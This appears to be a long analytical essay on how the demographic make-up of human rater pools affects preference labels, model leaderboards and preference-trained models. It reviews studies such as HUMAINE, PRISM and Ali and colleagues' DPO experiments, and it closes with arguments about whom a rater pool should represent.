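A pool's composition can change the label on an item only under two conditions. The groups must judge the item differently, and the pool's overall verdict must lie close enough to the cutoff for a change in their shares to push it across. With two groups, a change in Group A's share moves the pool's approval rate by

change in Group A's share × (*a* − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the groups' approval rates. In the running example, these are 50 points apart, so 14 extra percentage points of Group A raise approval by 7 points, enough to change the label. If the groups were only 5 points apart, the same change in the pool would move approval by 0.7 points. The label would then change only on items where the vote was almost tied already.

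Real groups of raters can disagree almost as much as those in the example or hardly at all, depending on what they judge and how researchers define the groups.

### Rankings by age, ethnicity and politics

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 language models by 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. All three authors work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Prolific makes its money by supplying people for studies, so it would benefit if developers decided they needed demographically balanced pools. It has published the data, so others can check the results.

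Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities, such as communication style. The team recruited people in 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK.

A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of these strata, so a simple count of votes by group would mix the effects of age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues separate them with an extended Bradley–Terry model that also allows for ties. Each language model has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for the rater's age group, another for their ethnic group and a third for their politics. The advantage of model X over model Y for a particular rater is

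(skill of X − skill of Y) + (sum of X's adjustments − sum of Y's adjustments) / √3

The statistical model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much the adjustments usually vary along each of the three axes. Adjustments supported by little data stay close to zero. For the overall ranking, the team weighted the groups by their shares in census data.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Two unrelated orderings of 28 models would differ by 9.3 places on average, so even the age groups agreed a good deal. Mistral's model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

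Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also led among older participants in both countries. A developer who only wanted to find the top model would therefore probably have picked it using many different rater pools, though not a pool of young Americans. The rest of the ranking is less certain because many lower-ranked models had scores too close to tell apart.

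Ranks that close would shift somewhat even between groups formed at random. Chance may explain much of the smaller shifts by ethnicity and politics, but it probably doesn't explain why ranks shifted most by age, since the demographic groups were similar in size, with about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons each. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have ranked the models differently partly because they asked about different things.

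### When groups prefer opposite models

*Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two groups of voters would pick opposite winners in a direct comparison of two models, which an average shift in rank doesn't show. It uses votes from LMArena, the leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, and groups them by the language of the prompt because the data contain nothing else about the voters. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the estimated probability that two randomly drawn groups would pick opposite winners is 42% to 47%.

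These five pairs are the most extreme of the 253 possible pairs of 23 models, so they don't show how common reversals are. In the pair with the highest rate, 54 of the 86 comparisons were in English, and most of those favored Claude Opus 4. The other 32 were in Chinese, Polish and Russian, and most votes in those languages favored Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published 47% equals 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), the chance that two comparisons drawn at random come from languages with opposite majorities. With only two groups of languages, that chance cannot exceed 50%. It depends on how many comparisons each group supplied, not on how strongly the groups disagreed.

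The majorities are based on only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. If two models were equally good, the English majority would oppose all three other majorities by chance about one time in eight. Some of the 253 pairs would therefore show this pattern without any real difference between the groups. Language also affects the models' answers, so a model that writes clumsy Polish will lose votes in Polish even if Polish and English speakers want the same things.

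Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger case when they show how sensitive some rules are to such differences. A maximal lottery applies the idea behind Nash learning to whole models, choosing a mix of them that no rival beats on average. In their hypothetical example, English speakers prefer Model 1 to both Model 2 and Model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The lottery always picks Model 1 if English speakers cast slightly more than half the votes, but picks Models 1 and 3 about equally often if they cast slightly less than half.

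The researchers propose a version of the lottery that protects the group with the lowest win rate. On the LMArena data, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the protective version split its picks among four models.

### Studies that find little difference

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found hardly any difference between demographic groups. They asked 550 people, mostly in the US and the UK, to choose between two actions in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each dilemma. One action always expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and the other went against it. In one dilemma, a manager who is afraid of layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an equally frightened team.

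Women and men each chose the assertive action 49% of the time. Women chose the empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%, while raters from England and the US both chose it 42% of the time. Excluding a few very small groups, the widest gap was six points, between raters aged 18 to 34, who chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54, who chose it 41% of the time.

This is good evidence that no large group was generally more assertive or empathetic in its advice. It is weaker evidence about individual labels, because each figure is an average over hundreds of dilemmas, in which opposite differences could cancel out, as the reversals between experts and crowdworkers did in Jha's ranking of models. Taubenfeld and colleagues' breakdown leaves out ethnicity and politics.

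Comparing people who judged the same item avoids this problem. Two datasets from 2023 made this possible on a useful scale. DICES, by Aroyo and colleagues, contains safety judgments of chatbot conversations, with an average of 81 ratings per item. POPQUORN, by Pei and Jurgens, averages about nine. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed both, along with the 2024 dataset D3CODE, to see how far demographics explain disagreement about what is offensive.

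Raters' characteristics, such as age and gender, explain very little of the variation among ratings of the same item. No single characteristic accounted for more than 1.7% of this variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

The same pattern appears in *P1SCO* (2026), a dataset in which people labeled social media comments for qualities such as trust and conflict. For most labels, people disagreed with members of their own group about as much as with everyone else. When raters labeled YouTube comments for conflict, for example, their overall agreement was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.36 among women, 0.34 among men, 0.36 among Americans and 0.38 among Britons.

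### Why a weak predictor can still change labels

Composition can matter even when these percentages are small, because a share of variation is a squared quantity and so makes a gap between groups look smaller than it is. If two groups are the same size and overall support for an item is 50%, the share of variation explained by group membership is the square of the gap between their approval rates. An explained share of 1.7% therefore corresponds to a gap of 13 percentage points.

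| Source of the explained share | Variation explained | Gap between two equal groups | Change in approval when one group's share rises by 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (highest) | 1.7% | 13 points | 1.8 points |
| POPQUORN (highest) | 2.6% | 16 points | 2.3 points |
| D3CODE (highest) | 6.2% | 25 points | 3.5 points |
| Running example | 25% | 50 points | 7 points |

The difference in agreement between pairs of raters is also the square of the gap in approval rates, so 3.1 points of extra agreement would correspond to approval rates about 18 points apart.

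If items' approval rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100% and large panels judged every item, the last column would also give the approximate percentage of majority labels that change. Under these assumptions, an ordinary recruiting error would reverse about 2% to 4% of labels. The running example may suggest a higher percentage because its two groups are twice as far apart as even the D3CODE figure implies. The percentage would be higher in a dataset with many contested items. The gaps are typical values across a dataset, and the groups may be much further apart on a few items.

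Wang and colleagues show how the effect of demographics emerges when judgments are combined. They had language models predict people's judgments with and without information about each rater's background. For models given only instructions and no further training, adding this information left average accuracy on individual judgments at about 59%, but reduced the squared error in predicting the average judgment on an item by about a third. The error fell because averaging cancels out individual quirks but not differences between groups.

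Small differences also add up across items. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) predicted which of five countries (Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) each of 500 people came from, using all of the person's answers to a values survey. The predictions were 89.4% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing.

Many answers together can reveal which group a person belongs to, even if each answer reveals little. Suppose two groups differ by 13 points on each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A guess at a person's group would be right about 57% of the time based on one answer and about 90% of the time based on all 100. Similarly, a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can learn a consistent preference too slight to see in any one rater's choice. However, survey questions are directly about religion, family and politics, while most chatbot requests don't involve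 these topics.

### Demographics and outlook

Demographic groups may also be a poor way to sort raters by what they want. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) compares demographics with short descriptions of a rater's values, which a language model writes from examples of that rater's judgments. The descriptions predicted judgments better in four of five datasets, but not in OpinionQA, which consists of questions from American opinion surveys. Predictions were generally best with both kinds of information. The descriptions have an advantage because they draw on the same kind of judgment they're meant to predict. Still, a developer who balances a pool by age and gender can't assume it's also balanced by outlook.

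Raters' ideology strongly affects how they judge political answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers to questions about 20 divisive issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They grouped participants by their position on each issue instead of by party. Approval scores range from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

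| Type of answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Gives a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Of the two one-sided answers, the one that takes the side of most raters gets the higher mean rating. Adding the balanced answer removes most of this dependence on the pool's make-up. On these averages, the balanced answer ranks first in any pool that is between about 22% and 78% conservative. So raters who disagree sharply about an issue can still agree on the best answer if it is among the options. The balanced answer works less well on some issues. On abortion, conservatives' approval of it was 26% lower than their approval of the answer that took their side.

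HUMAINE found only small differences by politics, which is compatible with Stray and colleagues' results because the two studies covered different topics. HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information, and their most common subjects included health, sports, technology and cooking. Stray and colleagues selected the issues on which American opinion is most divided. Raters' politics could therefore have little effect on a dataset of everyday questions overall, even if they strongly affected the labels on its few political items.

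Party affiliation also only roughly predicts opinions on these items. Many of Stray and colleagues' participants took conservative positions on some issues and liberal ones on others, and opinions on labor unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main left–right divide. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could therefore mostly support or mostly oppose the death penalty.

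### When the answers are too alike

Raters' labels can show a disagreement only if the answers they compare differ on the point in dispute. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some raters would prefer an answer that offers religious comfort, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate answers are secular, the raters must choose by length or tone, and the two groups' labels may look the same.

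*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, tested how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited a separate group of 15,000 people, nationally representative of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default. The researchers had selected the other three so that two represented opposite values and the third lay between them. They focused on two contrasts from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

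Preferences within every country clustered around the middle but extended well toward all four extremes. Most national averages don't show this spread. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all of the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. By the researchers' measure, the models matched the preferences of only 41% of participants.

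Developers usually get different candidate answers from the same model by letting chance affect its choice of words, but the values in the answers tend to stay the same. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one with traditional values, and 30% included at least one that emphasized security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that represented "diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

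They also tested what this means for training. An AI judge stood in for a pool in which every rater wants the same thing, choosing the answers to PRISM prompts that were closest to one value, such as traditionalism. Even so, models trained on ordinary candidate answers hardly moved toward that value, and the AI judge preferred them to the original model only about half the time. Training on the deliberately varied answers raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%.

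A developer who swapped one pool for another and saw no change in the trained model might therefore conclude that composition doesn't matter, when the candidate answers had left the pools little to disagree about. The original PRISM answers had the same problem, even though they came from 21 different models.

Participants in HUMAINE declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but a tie on the overall winner in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similar in this area, or that conversations about ordinary subjects rarely gave participants a chance to judge it. Under either explanation, the ties are weak evidence of whether the groups have the same safety standards.

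Deliberately varied answers can also make a dataset look more sensitive to rater composition than ordinary answers would. The 15,000 participants disagreed about answers that researchers had chosen to divide them, so their choices don't show how often they'd disagree about two typical drafts from the same model. In the first turn of each conversation in the Community Alignment dataset, raters chose among three varied answers and one default answer.

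## Experiments that change who the raters are

Groups of raters can disagree about many answers without changing the model a developer ends up with. To test whether the model changes, researchers have to swap the raters and keep the rest of the process the same. They have tried this by letting different samples of people choose among finished models and by training new models on the ratings of one group at a time.

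### Rankings by region

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. In the US and the UK, they matched participants to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set quotas so that a few countries with many Prolific workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, the dataset leans toward White, Western and educated people.

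The team asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a set of 21 that included GPT-4 and Claude 2, answered each opening message under instructions to use no more than 50 words. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

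Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models by their head-to-head wins. A model won if its answer scored more than five points higher than another model's answer to the same message. Models ranked higher the more time a hypothetical user would spend with them. This user starts with one model and is offered a random challenger at each step. The user switches with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model.

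Some models ranked quite differently in one region than they did overall:

| Region | Participants | Model | Change from overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | PaLM 2 (Google) | 4 places lower |
| Africa | 118 | Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 7 places higher |
| Asia | 60 | Llama 7B (Meta) | 7 places lower |

The two largest shifts come from the smallest groups. Sixty people supply only about eight comparisons for each pair of models. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, chance alone strongly affected which of the top ten models came out ahead. A model could therefore drop seven places in Asia even if Asian participants had the same tastes as everyone else. The American result is more reliable but smaller.

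Topics also varied by region. For example, Americans brought up abortion more often than participants from any other region. The topic affected the ranking too. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in open-topic ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

Occasionally, several participants sent the same message and got the same reply, which removes both problems. The highest and lowest scores for such a reply differed by 35 points on average. When one participant got two identical replies to a message, the scores differed by only 6 points on average, though it's easy to be consistent about replies shown together. Eight people's scores for a stock greeting that offered assistance ranged from 21 to 100. A greeting hardly raises questions of culture or values, so some of this spread probably comes from how people use the slider.

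### A sample chooses for everyone

Ideally, Kirk and colleagues would have trained a model on each group's feedback and measured how much other people liked it. That was beyond the scope of their project, so they had samples of participants choose among the 21 existing models. They used seven kinds of sample:

- 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched participants
- 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over

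The researchers ran the experiment separately for the US and the UK, drawing many samples of each kind. For each sample, they found the model that its members gave the highest mean rating. They then checked how four populations had rated that model: all participants in the country, those who weren't male, those who weren't White and those under 45.

Small samples were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Samples of 100 American men also made worse choices for the American participants as a whole than representative samples of 100 did. For any target mean rating, the representative sample's choice was at least as likely to reach it as the men's choice.

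More surprisingly, samples of 100 White Americans appeared to do better for the whole population than representative samples of the same size, but worse for people who weren't White. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of a population is White. White people rate model X 70 and model Y 64 on average, while everyone else rates X 60 and Y 68. The population's mean rating is then 67 for X and 65.2 for Y. Within each group, the difference between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 30 points.

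| | 100 White raters choose | 100 representative raters choose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they choose X | 98% | 72% |
| Expected rating by the whole population | 67.0 | 66.5 |
| Expected rating by people who aren't White | 60.2 | 62.2 |

White raters prefer X by six points, so a sample of 100 of them almost always picks X. The representative sample prefers X by only 1.8 points on average, so it often picks Y by chance. Picking Y lowers the average rating but benefits the minority. A representative sample of 10,000 would almost never pick Y, and the minority would then fare slightly worse than when 100 White raters choose. If this explains the result, a larger representative sample wouldn't help the minority as long as the option with the highest mean rating is chosen.

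Kirk and colleagues warn that apparent differences between groups could be noise, and that their samples are too small to be representative in respects they didn't measure. They got similar results with the British participants, and when they filled in estimated ratings for models that a participant hadn't seen. They couldn't tell whether the groups wanted different things or had talked to the models about different subjects.

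The design also puts samples from a single group at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the same participants' ratings to choose a model and to measure how well it suited people. A representative sample includes some of the women whose ratings are later used to measure how well the chosen model suits women, while a sample of men includes none of them. Chance variation in those women's ratings therefore favors the representative sample, even if men and women have identical tastes on average. Choosing the model with one half of the participants and measuring with the other half would remove this advantage.

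No model was a majority favorite. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of getting a participant's top rating when it appeared. It usually faced three rivals, so a model chosen at random would win about 25% of the time. Its chance of beating all 20 other models at once could only be lower. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That is plausible, but the 45% figure doesn't establish it, because even if everyone had the same tastes, the best model overall would sometimes give a worse answer than one of its three rivals.

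### Differences that look larger in odds

Training models on different groups' ratings comes closer to the experiment Kirk and colleagues had in mind. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. About three people judged each answer.

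All the prompts concerned gender, and many were hostile. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes with instructions to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants therefore had plenty to disagree about, unlike raters in the kind of dataset that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* criticizes, who see several similar drafts.

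Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in the odds of giving a higher rating on a scale of disagree, neutral and agree, not in the ratings themselves. They come from a regression that accounts for participants' other characteristics. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1 to 1. Odds 18% lower would mean that 45% of men agree, a gap of five percentage points.

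| Comparison | Quality | Reported difference | Share who agree, if 50% of the comparison group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Black with White participants | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
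| Black with White participants | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

The abstract reports 27.9% as the figure for emotional awareness, but it is the figure for sensitivity. Ali and colleagues' 2026 conference version repeats the mistake, which makes little difference because the two figures are almost the same.

These gaps of 5 to 13 points are probably real. The researchers tested 70 differences, and only these seven were statistically significant. All seven had p-values of 0.01 or less, while chance alone would produce about one result that strong on average. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

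### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train models on the ratings of one group at a time. Each comparison between two groups used the same number of ratings from each. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

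| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but they come from replacing one group entirely with another, a choice developers seldom face. If the effect is proportional to a group's share of the ratings, reducing women's share from 50% to 36% would raise toxicity by only about 0.005. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 from its level before training.

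Using seven models guards against a result that depends on the quirks of one model, but it doesn't show that other raters from the same groups would have produced the same differences. The dataset had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If all seven models learned from the same sets of ratings, an unusual set would have affected them all.

Training on different groups' ratings of one quality produced no significant differences in the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ significantly in emotional awareness from those trained on men's, and models trained on liberal and White participants' ratings of emotional awareness didn't differ significantly in toxicity from those trained on the other groups' ratings. However, training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on everyone's ratings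 of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15. The choice of group could therefore also have affected the other quality, but by too little for the experiment to detect.

### Generous raters and lower scores

Conservative and Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This can happen because generous raters accept weaker answers. Suppose four answers have emotional awareness levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A strict rater accepts only the 4, while a generous rater accepts the 2, 3 and 4, which average 3. A model that learns to imitate accepted answers would therefore learn a less emotionally aware style from the generous rater.

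Women were more likely than men to call an answer toxic, and models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better.

This explanation works only if training depends on a cutoff between good and bad answers. If training depends only on which of two answers got the higher rating, generosity makes no difference unless it produces ties. A rater who gives both answers a 5, for example, expresses no preference between them. Ali and colleagues describe their training data in both ways, so it's unclear how much generosity contributed.

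Another possible explanation is that the AI scorer, GPT-4o-mini, may score emotional awareness more like White or liberal raters do. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could then get a lower score even if Black users found it more emotionally aware. Training more models wouldn't reveal this bias, because the same scorer would judge them all.

Ali and colleagues checked the scorer against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about ten points, while the group differences are five points or less. Two experts also can't show whether the scorer treats different groups' standards equally. To test that, members of each group would have to rate the answers of both models.

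Answer length could also matter. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a later experiment that trained models on people's preferences, participants preferred the trained models, but these models' first answers were 71 characters longer. Much of their advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. If one group of raters favors long answers more than another does, the difference between the models trained on their preferences may partly be due to length.

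### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of combining toxicity ratings from the same raters. For each, they measured how much toxicity changed from the untrained models. The label counts below follow from the dataset's size and how often raters disagreed.

| Method | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
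| Mean, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority vote weakens training by suppressing minority views.

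The conditions used different amounts of data, though. Keeping every rating supplied about three times as many labels as majority vote. Raters disagreed on about 85% of answers, so the unanimous condition used only the remaining 15%. Its poor result may simply reflect a lack of data.

Comparing the mean with majority vote avoids this problem, because both produce one label per answer. The mean did much better than majority vote and nearly as well as keeping every rating. But the mean doesn't preserve disagreement any more than a vote does, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as ratings of 3, 3 and 3 do. The researchers' explanation therefore doesn't account for the mean's success.

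Noise is a more likely explanation. Many panels of two or three people were tied on the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues broke these ties at random, so the "majority" label was often the opinion of one randomly chosen rater. This would explain why majority vote did barely better than using one rater throughout. The mean uses every rating, so individual errors partly cancel out.

The comparison of rating scales has a similar flaw. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings. For the two-point scale, they also discarded all neutral ratings, which left less data.

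The choice of training method made about four times as much difference as the choice between men's and women's ratings. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159. GRPO, which rewards the better answers among several that the model itself writes, lowered it by only 0.020.

All these results may be specific to the models used. The models were small and mostly modified to remove safety restrictions, so their toxicity started high and could drop substantially. Two of them did no better than guessing on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test.

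### Toxicity and fair representation

Ali and colleagues conclude that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes", but their toxicity measure can't support the claim about inclusion, because a model can become less toxic by following fewer people. A developer who recorded only the harshest rating from each panel would probably reduce toxicity further, but would represent the other raters worse than a majority vote does. In the comparison by gender, women's ratings produced the less toxic models, so a developer who cared only about the toxicity score would exclude men.

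The score also hides disagreement about what counts as toxic. Suppose one group considers a blunt answer about gender roles rude, and another considers it honest. A judge who shares the first group's view gives a better toxicity score to a model that always avoids bluntness, even if that model serves the second group poorly. To measure representation, researchers would need to collect ratings of the trained model's answers from both groups and report each group's ratings separately.

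## Whom a rater pool should stand for

A rater pool can be skewed only relative to a target population. Forty physicians are a badly skewed sample of the public, but they may be a good choice for checking drug doses. A developer has to decide what the raters' judgments are for before asking whether the pool has too many men, graduates or Americans. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority.

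### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own beliefs and preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think a rater got an answer wrong, they have no reason to defer to the rater. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's labelers for agreement with its researchers, which fits this role.

Raters in the evidence role know something the designers don't, so their judgments give the designers a reason to change their minds. Raters may supply evidence about the world, such as whether a claim is true, or about a community, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive.

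In the authority role, the judgments count because of who the raters are. They give the designers a reason to act even if there is no correct answer. Coyne compares such a pool to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have this authority, but a group can acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to let it decide.

| Role | Raters to recruit | Is disagreement a sign of error? |
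|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Usually |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Often |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community, or people who know its views well | No |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the population | No |

A developer can't consistently treat a rater pool as both a representative authority and an extension of the researchers' own judgment. Dismissing raters who disagree with the researchers removes the independence that gives a representative pool its standing. A company that did this and then announced that the public had decided would be denying responsibility for its own choices. A pool can, however, serve as both evidence and authority. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are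 chosen at random.

Coyne also separates diversity from representation. A diverse pool includes many kinds of people, while a representative one includes them in the same proportions as the population. Diversity matters more when raters are there to spot harms. If 1% of users have a particular illness, a representative pool of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them. A developer who wants to know which answers endanger these users should recruit several of them.

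### A dose, a slur and an election

Coyne says raters play the evidence role when they judge whether a chatbot has given the right medication dose, and this judgement calls for experts. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked non-experts to rate answers to questions from an online health platform. On average, the participants rated AI answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as highly as answers written by doctors. The AI model is old by now, but the problem was that participants were poor at spotting errors, and a larger sample of the public would be too.

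Patients can still judge some things that doctors can't. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians' ratings clearly separated three chatbots, while ten lay people rated them much alike. Only the physicians were asked about accuracy, so this doesn't show that the lay raters missed differences in it. They judged whether the answers were trustworthy, useful and easy to understand. Lay raters tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. A developer could therefore ask doctors about the dose and patients about the explanation, in line with Coyne's advice to split a judgment into parts and recruit raters separately for each.

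Which doctors to recruit seems to matter less. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met medical criteria. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but consistent differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels. A different physician could still have changed many individual labels, because the 2.4% excludes disagreements specific to a case and at least half of the cases had only two raters. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, so telling raters more about the patient may help more than changing the mix of doctors.

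Slurs that some groups have reclaimed for their own use are a harder case. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so raters supply evidence about a community's views, but the developer has to decide which community. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), raters judged posts with reclaimed slurs harmful in 15.5% of cases if the post's author belonged to the group and 82.4% if not. A nationally representative pool would contain few people who use these words. If the group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of five includes at least one member 23% of the time and a majority of members about 0.1% of the time.

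Recruiting only members avoids that problem but may not produce a single answer. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for people who work in AI, so the study can't show what any of these communities thinks. But it does show that raters who share an identity and much of their professional background can still disagree, so a developer who hired two members would learn mainly what those two thought.

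Coyne recommends the authority role for political controversy and gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won but argues that refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The example is debatable, since a vote for refusal would deny users an easily established fact, and abortion policy fits the role better.

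The two sides of an issue can count equally even when one is larger. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level of approval possible. Under this definition, a side with 30% of the population counts as much as one with 70%, although their framework also allows proportional weights. A developer who wants neutral answers in this sense needs enough raters on each side of every issue, whatever the national split.

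### The argument for mirroring the public

The case for a representative pool can be set out in four steps:

1. Preference labels shape a system that many people use.
2. On questions of value, no expert answer settles the matter.
3. The people affected have a claim to be counted.
4. The rater pool should therefore mirror them.

Critics of the first step can point out that labels are only one influence on a model. Xu and colleagues think the text a model first learns from probably affects its ideological leanings even more. Users can also switch to another chatbot, and Coyne argues that property rights give developers a say in how their product talks, especially in matters of style. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) add that anyone who objects to coercion through an AI system's values has to show that the system can coerce its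 users. This is easier to show if a few companies supply most chatbots, or if a public office uses one to make decisions about people who can't go elsewhere.

The second step relies on reasonable people disagreeing about what is right, and even about whether there is a right answer. This creates what Steingrüber and Baum call a "justificatory gap", because a developer who can't prove that the chosen values are correct needs to justify them some other way, such as by a fair procedure. Defenders of expertise can reply that disagreement doesn't make every judgment equally good. Condorcet's jury theorem is little help here because it assumes there is a correct answer, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could vote too and claim the same benefit. They favor hybrids, such as having the public identify the relevant considerations and experts add any it missed.

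Raters' choices can also be a poor guide to their values. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people requested truthfulness more than any other value, yet they sometimes picked answers with more errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preference a person expresses in a task from what would benefit them and from what they would think best overall. Labels from a perfectly representative pool could therefore still train a model to make mistakes that most of the population would reject if they noticed them.

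A representative pool may have preferences that harm others. If most of the pool enjoys jokes that demean a minority, a model trained to please the pool will learn to write them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a "non-negotiable" floor and accepts that it would rule out a vast range of actual preferences. A supporter of representative pools can accept a floor too, because representing people doesn't mean granting everything they want. But someone has to decide what the floor rules out, and the argument for representing people applies to that decision as well.

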